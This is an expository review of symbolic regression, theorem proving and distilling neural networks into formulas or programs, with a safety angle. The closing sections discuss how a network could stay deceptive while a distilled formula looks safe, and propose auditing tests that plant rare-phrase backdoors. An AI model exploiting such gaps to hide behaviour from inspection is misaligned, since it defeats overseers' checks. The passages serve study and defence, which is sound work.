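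*Symbolic Regression Driven by Training Data and Prior Knowledge* (2020) describes the drawbacks of checking constraints with a solver. Each query takes a lot of computation, and the search can use only +, −, × and ÷, because solvers don't fully support functions such as sines and exponentials. The solver can also give false positives and false negatives. The paper's own method checks the constraints at sample points instead, which takes less computation but doesn't prove that the formula satisfies them between those points.

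### Testing a formula against a theory

A formula can have all the right bounds and slopes and still contradict known physics. *AI Descartes* (Cornelio, Dash and colleagues, 2021) therefore combines symbolic regression with an automated theorem prover. The user writes down the relevant theory as axioms. The search generates formulas from the data, and the prover tries to derive each one from the axioms. If a formula doesn't follow, the prover can sometimes show this by finding a point that satisfies the axioms but not the formula.

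For Kepler's third law, the axioms described gravity, centrifugal force, the balance between them, the centre of mass and the orbital period. None of the formulas found from real measurements followed from these axioms, although some came close. Even a formula of the right form cannot be derived from them if a fitted constant is slightly off.

Cornelio and colleagues therefore also calculated the largest relative difference between each formula and the one the theory implies. They did this over the whole region spanned by the data, including the gaps between measurements, which helps identify formulas that fit the data points but are inaccurate elsewhere. In a problem about gases sticking to surfaces, the theory contained constants that depend on the material. The prover only had to show that suitable values exist, and it succeeded for one of the formulas.

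*Evolving Scientific Discovery by Unifying Data and Background Knowledge with AI Hilbert* (Cory-Wright, Cornelio and colleagues, 2023) uses the theory during the search. Its system requires axioms written as polynomial equations or inequalities. When all the axioms are equations, it looks for a new equation that is a sum of the axioms, each multiplied by some polynomial. The multipliers give a proof that anyone can check by expanding brackets.

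The running example shows how this works. Let s be the chance of success under Laplace's rule. The axioms are

s(x + 2) − (x + 1) = 0 and y − x·s = 0.

Multiplying the first by x and the second by x + 2 and adding the results gives

(x + 2)y − x² − x = 0.

The terms containing s cancel, leaving the running example. The derivation needs no data and works even though nobody measured s.

When some axioms are doubtful, data can help choose among them. For Kepler's law, Cory-Wright and colleagues added a false axiom to five true ones. The false axiom was a formula that ignores the mass of the smaller body, which matters little for a planet but a lot for a double star. The system could use at most five of the six axioms and had to fit measurements of double stars as closely as possible. It returned the correct law with a proof.

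In a similar test on Einstein's formula for moving clocks, the system rejected a false axiom about the speed of light. The test was easier than it sounds because the researchers had specified that the system must reject one of two particular axioms.

Data can also make up for missing axioms. With the full set of true axioms, the system can derive Kepler's law without data. It needs at least 46 noise-free data points when the centre-of-mass axiom is missing, and at least 71 when it has no axioms.

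The time and memory needed grow quickly with the size of the problem. Deriving the power of gravitational waves from two orbiting bodies involved 416,392 candidate terms and used a machine with 640 gigabytes of memory. Writing out the problem took four hours, and solving it took seven seconds. The system couldn't handle problems with more than 15 variables when the proofs needed polynomials of degree 20 or higher. Theories that involve integrals or differential equations often don't fit the polynomial form.

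A good formula may also fail to follow from a theory because the theory is incomplete. In *AI Noether*, Srivastava, Dash and colleagues (2025) take a formula and an incomplete set of axioms and search for the missing axioms. When they removed one axiom from known theories, their system recovered it in almost every case. With two or three missing, it succeeded in 25% to 60% of cases, depending on the theory.

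Their results also show why deriving a formula from a theory doesn't confirm the theory. In one small example, six pairs of axioms imply the same equation. When the researchers removed the axiom linking frequency and period from the theory for Kepler's law, the system returned the correct relation, ωp = 1, but also ωp = −1. Either relation is enough to derive the law, but the second implies a negative period, which makes no physical sense.

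### Proof assistants

Computer algebra programs sometimes make calculation mistakes. A proof assistant such as Lean checks that each step of a proof follows from the axioms of mathematics, as *Construction-Verification* (2026) explains. Researchers don't seem to have connected Lean to a symbolic regression program yet, but recent work on inequalities would suit many formulas.

*From LLM-Generated Conjectures to Lean Formalizations* (2026) describes a system that proves a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares. A language model helps find the squares. Lean then expands both sides of the equation to confirm they are equal, and applies rules such as "a square can't be negative".

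A proof of this kind works for the running example. Adding 0.2 to the formula gives

y + 0.2 = ((x + 0.6)² + 0.04)/(x + 2).

For x > −2, the numerator and denominator are both positive, so y is above −0.2. This proof covers every x above −2, whereas interval arithmetic is not much use without limits on the inputs.

### Comparison with neural networks

Black-box models allow proofs too. A network of ReLU units is a formula, though usually an enormous one, and interval arithmetic works on it. But the same inputs reach the output along many paths, so the intervals widen quickly. For example, two ReLU units can calculate max(x, 0) − max(x − 1, 0). For x between 0 and 10, the true range of this expression is 0 to 1, but interval arithmetic gives −9 to 10.

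An exact check has to consider which units are on or off. Once these states are fixed, the network is a linear function whose slope is easy to find. But 20 units can have about a million combinations of states, and 300 can have about 10⁹⁰, so solvers rule out large groups of combinations at once.

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that checking properties of networks of ReLU units is NP-complete in general. They also proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLU units each, although some of the proofs took hours. Later programs can check much larger networks, but mostly for narrower properties, such as whether tiny changes to a particular image can alter its label.

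Haider and colleagues describe a method by Liu and colleagues for proving that a ReLU network is monotonic. If the proof fails, the method strengthens a penalty on violations and retrains the network. Another approach makes this check unnecessary by allowing only positive weights on the paths from an input to the output. If every unit is also an increasing function, the output cannot fall as that input rises. The restriction may make the network less accurate.

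For a formula with a dozen operations, a person can often do comparable checks by hand. But short formulas aren't always easier for a solver. ReLU networks consist of linear pieces, which solvers can handle exactly. The same solvers may be unable to handle a formula that contains even one sine or exponential. The long raw formulas that MorphingNet produces may also have the same problem with wide intervals as a network.

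The properties to prove are also easier to state in symbolic regression, which usually deals with measured quantities. People can write rules about the signs, slopes and limits of these quantities, but nobody can write down what makes a picture show a porcupine, so nobody can prove that an image network always recognizes one.

### What a proof leaves open

A proof about a formula doesn't show that the formula describes the world correctly. For x ≥ 0, the wrong formula x²/(x + 1) starts at 0, always increases, never exceeds x and approaches x − 1, just as the running example does. A user could prove all four properties and still have predictions that are off by up to 0.17. Only data or a sound theory can show which of the two formulas is right. A derivation from a theory is no more reliable than the theory's axioms, which is why Cory-Wright and colleagues call their proofs conditional on the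 background theory.

A proof also doesn't ensure that the inputs stay within the range it covers. The running example stays between 0 and 9.17 for x between 0 and 10, but at x = −1.9 it gives 17.1. If a faulty sensor sends −1.9, the proof doesn't apply. The software that uses the formula can reject inputs outside the range, but someone has to add that check.

The property may also be wrong. If engineers mistakenly believe that friction always falls with temperature, a search constrained by that belief will return a formula in which it does. Errors can also enter when people translate a property into formal language. Lean's standard library defines division by zero as zero, so Lean would accept a proof that the running example equals 0 at x = −2, although the formula is undefined there.

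*A Domain-Specific Harness for End-to-End Automation of Optimization Research* (2026) addresses this risk through human review. Its system writes theorems and proofs in Lean, and both Lean and a separate verifier check them. The result counts as formally verified only after the human authors confirm that the Lean statements express what the paper claims.

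## Replacing parts of a trained network with formulas

Proving properties of large networks is hard, so some researchers extract a formula or a program from a trained network and work with that instead. Symbolic distillation works on a whole network or on one of its parts. A part is often easier to distil because it may have few inputs and only one task. The resulting formula can describe the part or replace it.

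### The procedure

Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026), in *SymTorch*, present a software package that automates most of the work. The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a component of the trained network.
2. Run the network on sample data and record the component's inputs and outputs.
3. If there are too many of them for a symbolic search, reduce their number, for example by keeping only the few directions in which they vary most (principal component analysis).
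4. Fit a formula to each output and pick one from the Pareto front. SymTorch uses PySR for this.
5. Put the formulas in the component's place. The rest of the network can then train further to compensate for their errors.
6. Measure the fidelity of the formulas, and measure how well the whole network still does its task.

Step 6 needs both measurements because they can disagree. Later layers may amplify a small error in a formula, or ignore a large one.

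### Formulas for one input and formulas for all

Some formulas describe a network's behaviour only near one input. Suppose a network has learned the running example, y = (x² + x)/(x + 2). Near x = 0 its output is close to 0.5x, which explains how a small change in x affects the prediction there. But at x = 10, 0.5x gives 5 while the true value is 9.17, so the formula can't replace the network.

LIME, a popular explanation method, approximates a network around a chosen input with a linear formula. SymTorch includes SLIME, a method by Fong and Motani that fits a symbolic formula instead. Tan and colleagues compared the two on eight tables of data, using five inputs from each. SLIME's formulas usually matched the network much more closely than LIME's, but sometimes still matched it poorly. On the two tables with numerical outputs, SLIME did worse than a constant would have around four of the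 ten inputs, and LIME did worse around nine. On a table of census data, one SLIME formula almost exactly matched the network's probabilities at the chosen input but agreed with the network's decision on only about a third of the nearby points.

A formula that replaces a component has to work for every input the component will receive. The experiments below are mostly of this kind.

### Force laws from graph networks

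The approach goes back to *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* by Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), who trained graph networks to predict how particles accelerate. In these networks, an edge model takes the properties of two particles and produces a message, which is a list of numbers. The network adds up the messages sent to each particle, and a node model turns the total into an acceleration. Newtonian mechanics has the same structure. Each particle in a pair exerts a force on the other, the forces on a particle add up, and dividing the total by the particle's mass gives its acceleration.

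This structure makes the symbolic search much smaller. If the edge and node models each have a billion candidate formulas, a search for both at once must cover 10¹⁸ combinations. Once the network has learned the two functions separately, a formula for each can be searched for on its own, which leaves two billion candidates in total.

Forces add up, so the node model must give the same result whether it processes two messages together or processes them separately and adds the results. This means it must be linear in the messages. If each message has exactly as many numbers as the force has components, the node model can also be inverted, and each message is the true force up to a linear transformation such as a rotation.

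In tests on eight simulations, the true forces explained at most 4% of the variation in the strongest message components when messages had 100 numbers and no restriction, but at least 94% when messages had only two or three numbers, matching the dimensions of the simulation. A penalty on the size of the messages worked almost as well for gravity-like forces and springs, but failed completely for electric charges.

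Cranmer and colleagues then used Eureqa to recover known force laws from the messages. They also applied the method to simulated dark matter, where nobody knew the formula, and found a new one that predicts how concentrated a clump is from the clumps around it. On data unlike the training data, the extracted formulas predicted better than the graph network, so they can't have been faithful to the network there. *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* (2019), an earlier version of the work, had already fitted formulas to messages for gravity-like and spring forces.

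### SymTorch on physics problems

Tan and colleagues repeated the force-law experiment with four forces in two dimensions. They fitted formulas to two message components per force, so each type of network could yield up to eight correct forms. The last column gives the average error in the predicted accelerations for electric charges.

| Messages | Correct forms (of 8) | Error for charges |
|---|---|---|
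| 100 numbers | 4 | 18.2 |
| 100 numbers, penalty on size | 6 | 18.1 |
| 100 numbers, random noise and a penalty | 4 | 39.8 |
| 2 numbers from the start | 8 | 19.1 |
| 100 numbers, cut to 2 during training | 8 | 19.4 |

Some of the "correct" forms have a small extra constant or leave out one direction. The unrestricted network predicted the motion of charges slightly better than either of the networks that gave eight correct forms, but neither of its two formulas for charges was right. Good predictions therefore don't guarantee that a component contains an extractable law.

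Even a correct formula may represent a different quantity from the one a physicist expects. The formulas for two of the forces left out the mass of the particle receiving the message because the edge model had learned accelerations instead of forces. The node model therefore did not have to divide by the mass. Training does not favour forces over accelerations, since both give the same predictions.

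In a second experiment, Tan and colleagues replaced a small network inside a larger one with three formulas. The data were ten-number observations of the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos with three underlying variables. One layer compressed each observation to three numbers, the small network predicted their rates of change, and another layer converted the result back. Using the formulas instead raised the mean squared error on the training trajectory from 8.2 to 15.7, and further training of the outer layers lowered it to 12.7. All three errors are below 0.2% of the variance. On 200 new trajectories, the version with formulas had much lower errors than the original, both before and after the further training. Tan and colleagues suspect that the small network had overfitted to its single training trajectory.

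A third experiment replaced whole networks with formulas. Each network was trained on ten data points, with a penalty for violating a known differential equation. For heat spreading along a rod, PySR returned sin(3.144x)·e^(−1.981t), while the exact solution is sin(πx)·e^(−1.974t). For a damped oscillator, it found the right form but gave a frequency of 19.6 instead of 19.9 and missed a small phase shift. Because training already used the governing equations, the experiment shows that distillation can turn a network's approximate solution into a formula, but not that it can discover the physics.

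### Replacing layers of a language model

Tan and colleagues also replaced multilayer perceptrons in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model with 28 layers. Each layer contains one of these blocks, which takes in 1,536 numbers and returns another 1,536. They reduced the inputs to 32 principal components and the outputs to eight, then fitted eight formulas per block. They measured the damage by perplexity, which is lower when the model gives the actual next word a higher probability. The original model had a perplexity of 10.79. They started with the blocks whose replacement did the least damage.

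| Blocks replaced | Rise in perplexity with formulas | Rise if the blocks are skipped | Gain in speed | Memory saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 2.4% | 2.7% |
| 4 | 2.55 | 3.82 | 9.8% | 10.7% |
| 7 | 6.38 | 9.26 | 18.7% | 18.7% |
| 10 | 19.72 | 40.82 | 28.8% | 26.8% |

Replacing a single block with formulas raised perplexity about four-fifths as much as skipping the block. Most of that increase came from reducing the block's inputs and outputs to a few components. Keeping the original block but reducing its inputs and outputs in the same way raised perplexity by 0.45, almost as much as using the formulas.

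The errors also compound. When Tan and colleagues replaced the ten blocks in the last row one at a time, the increases in perplexity added up to about 5, but replacing them together raised it by almost 20. Some blocks can't be replaced this way. In the second layer, the reduction alone raised perplexity by 4.8, and the formulas raised it by 1,982.

Tan and colleagues conclude that the models with one to seven replaced blocks are on the Pareto front of speed and perplexity among models of similar size, but their measurements support this only for the models with one to four. Llama-3.2-1B has the same perplexity as the model with five replaced blocks (14.21) and is 14% faster. It is also faster than the models with six and seven replaced blocks, and has lower perplexity than either.

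The formulas do little for transparency either, because their inputs are mixtures of 1,536 activations that have no names. OccamNet's rule over ResNet features has the same problem.

In another experiment, the researchers treated a small Llama model as a single function and fitted formulas to its answers to arithmetic questions. For the product of two three-digit numbers, PySR selected

x₁·(x₀ + 1/(1.66 − 31.3·sin(x₀))).

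Tan and colleagues interpreted the extra term as a systematic error in the model's arithmetic. But it is hard to see why a mistake in multiplication would depend on the sine of a whole number, and the search may have fitted a few scattered wrong answers. The plain product x₀x₁ was also on the Pareto front.

### From a recurrent network to a Python program

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, extract programs with loops. Their method, MIPS, uses a recurrent network that reads a list one item at a time. At each step, a function f combines the new item with the network's hidden state, which is its memory, and a function g turns the new state into an output. MIPS proceeds as follows:

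1. Train networks of various sizes and look for the smallest one that makes no mistakes in testing.
2. Simplify its weights by changing the coordinates of the hidden state, which leaves the outputs unchanged. Round any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.
3. Group the hidden states into clusters and label each cluster with whole numbers or bits. For example, if the states are 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, all the gaps are multiples of 1.5, so the labels can be 1, 2, 4 and 5.
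4. Write f and g as lookup tables over these labels. The network is now a finite-state machine, a device that moves between a fixed set of states according to a table.
5. Search for a short formula that reproduces each table, and insert the formulas into a Python loop.

For the addition of two binary numbers, the hidden states formed four clusters, enough to encode two bits. One bit was the current digit of the answer and the other was the carry. The extracted program adds the two digits and the carry, writes 1 if the total is odd, and carries 1 if it is more than one. Children learn the same method for decimal numbers. Michaud and colleagues then used Dafny, a language for verifying programs, to prove that this method adds any two binary numbers correctly, including those outside the test set.

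Step 2 can make a program much easier to read. The program for adding the last five numbers in a list stored those numbers and added them when step 2 was used, but without it had starting values such as 198 and 483 with no obvious purpose.

MIPS produced a fully correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. The results for some groups of tasks show where it works:

| Task | Solved |
|---|---|
| Repeat the current item or an earlier one | 7 of 7 |
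| Add up all the numbers so far, or the last two to seven | 7 of 7 |
| Simulate motion under a simple force | 3 of 4 |
| Add two numbers digit by digit, in base 2 to 7 | 1 of 6 (base 2) |
| Keep a running total modulo 3 to 8 | 1 of 6 (modulo 3) |
| Find the smallest, largest or most common value so far | 0 of 5 |
| Divide a binary number by 3, 5 or 7 | 0 of 3 |

Michaud and colleagues kept only the tasks that their networks learned perfectly, so in all 30 failures MIPS could not extract a correct program from a network that had learned the task. They describe two main causes. Sometimes noise put a few wrong entries in the lookup table, so no short formula matched it, although a person could still guess the rule from the table. In other cases, such as finding the most common value, the network stored information in continuous quantities rather than in a fixed set of states.

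GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from that period, solved 30 of the tasks from examples, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. That comparison is out of date because current language models are far stronger, but this doesn't affect the extraction results, which concern what was inside the trained networks.

### Learning with networks and running verified code

In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose this division of labour for powerful AI in general. Neural networks are good at learning because gradients show how to improve each weight. Gradients are no longer needed after training, and they argue that ordinary software could do the same job about as efficiently from then on. In their plan, AI discovers the algorithm, and people, with AI assistance, specify what the software must and must not do. AI then writes the code and a proof that the code meets the specification.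 Secure hardware runs the code only if it can verify the proof.

A language model could write the code directly, or tools could extract it from a trained network. People would only have to understand the specification and the proof checker, not the code or the proof. The checker can be as short as 300 lines of Python.

The plan depends on the network's knowledge having a form that a computer can verify. Knowledge of binary addition has such a form, but the Qwen experiment gives little reason to expect one for knowledge of language. Tegmark and Omohundro reply that the code can be complicated, since machines will find the proofs. That answers the worry about whether humans can understand the code, but not the worry about how long the proofs might be. For example, copying a network's weights into a Python program produces code that is as hard to verify as the network was.

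Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured how understanding affects the length of a proof. They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, then proved lower bounds on their accuracy. By studying the weights, they found that the transformers pay most attention to the largest number and copy it to the output. Different proofs used more or less of this explanation:

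| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try all 17 million inputs | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Treat attention and copying separately, which reduces the inputs to check | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also use the explanation of how attention works | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Approximate one further part crudely | 2²¹ | 0.0003% |

The true accuracy was 99.92% throughout. A lower proven figure reflects only worst-case assumptions about whatever the explanation left out. Among proofs of the same length, the bound was tighter when the explanation was closer to the actual weights, so a proof can also be used to test an explanation.

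These assumptions are a serious obstacle for larger networks. When Gross and colleagues approximated several matrices in a row, each error was small, but the proof had to allow for the errors combining in the worst possible way, which made the bound useless. The researchers expect similar trouble across the layers of larger networks. Their transformers had a single layer, and even trying every input would take about 80 times as many operations for inputs of five numbers as for inputs of four.

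This also weakens Tegmark and Omohundro's argument that proof is the only route to safety. They reason that if a safety property of a finite system has no proof, there must be some way to violate it. That is correct, but a proof may exist and be too long for anyone to find, so the lack of a known proof doesn't show that a system is unsafe.

Extraction also has to be faithful, at least for some purposes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, discusses simpler models that stand in for a network. Such a model can give the same outputs as the network through different calculations, so the network could still be deceptive even if researchers find no sign of deception in the simpler model. Even careful explanations can be incomplete. The survey describes an explanation of how small networks learn certain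 algebraic operations, and how two later teams each found gaps in the previous account.

Tegmark and Omohundro's plan avoids much of this problem because the extracted code runs in place of the network. If the code is a poor copy of the network, it performs worse, but it still meets the specification as long as its proof is valid. The problem remains in full when the network keeps running and people rely on the formula to judge it.

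The plan then depends heavily on the specification. A copy that differs from the network in a way the specification doesn't mention could do harm and still pass every check. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that nobody knows how to write "don't harm humans" as a formal condition. They reply that work can start with the many useful conditions that are easy to state, such as that nobody can log in to a computer without valid credentials. This is a good case for verified security software, but a much weaker one for the claim that proof can control a general AI system, whose possible harms are hard to list.

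Barez and colleagues recommend a combination of methods instead, with behavioural tests, adversarial tests and formal verification where possible.

### Testing for the cases a formula misses

The main danger of a distilled formula is that people will trust it because they can read it, even when it leaves out the rare cases that matter. Suppose a formula matches a component exactly on 9,990 of 10,000 inputs and is off by three standard deviations of the output on the other ten. Its R² is still 0.991. If the network does something dangerous only on those ten inputs, it will look safe to anyone who relies on the formula.

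The first test uses held-out inputs from the same source as the data used to fit the formula. It should report the largest errors as well as the average, and people should look at the inputs that caused the largest errors. The test set needs to be large enough to include rare cases. If one input in 1,000 triggers unusual behaviour, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none, while a sample of about 3,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one.

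Shifted inputs come from a different source than the data used to fit the formula. Tan and colleagues fitted and tested their language-model formulas on Wikipedia text, so a natural next test would be computer code, conversations or other languages. Barez and colleagues warn that under such a shift, tools for monitoring or steering a network can stop working without any sign of an error. A formula that replaces a component could fail in the same way.

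A search for adversarial inputs changes the network's input step by step to widen the gap between the formula's output and the component's. In SymTorch, the formula and the component are both differentiable, so gradients can guide the search. The search should vary the input to the whole network, because some values that would produce a large gap may never reach the component. A failed search doesn't prove that no bad input exists, though interval bounds on the gap can sometimes prove it for a small component.

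These tests compare outputs, so they can't show whether the formula and the network work in the same way. To test that, Barez and colleagues suggest interchange interventions. Researchers run the network on two inputs, copy an internal value from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes as the formula predicts. For example, in a graph network that has learned a 1/r² force, researchers could replace one particle's message with the message it would send from twice as far away. That particle's contribution to the acceleration should fall to a quarter.

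Researchers can also test the people doing the distillation. One team trains a network to behave oddly after a rare phrase, and another team distils the network without knowing about the phrase. If the second team misses the planted behaviour, its failure to find problems in other networks is weak evidence that those networks are safe.
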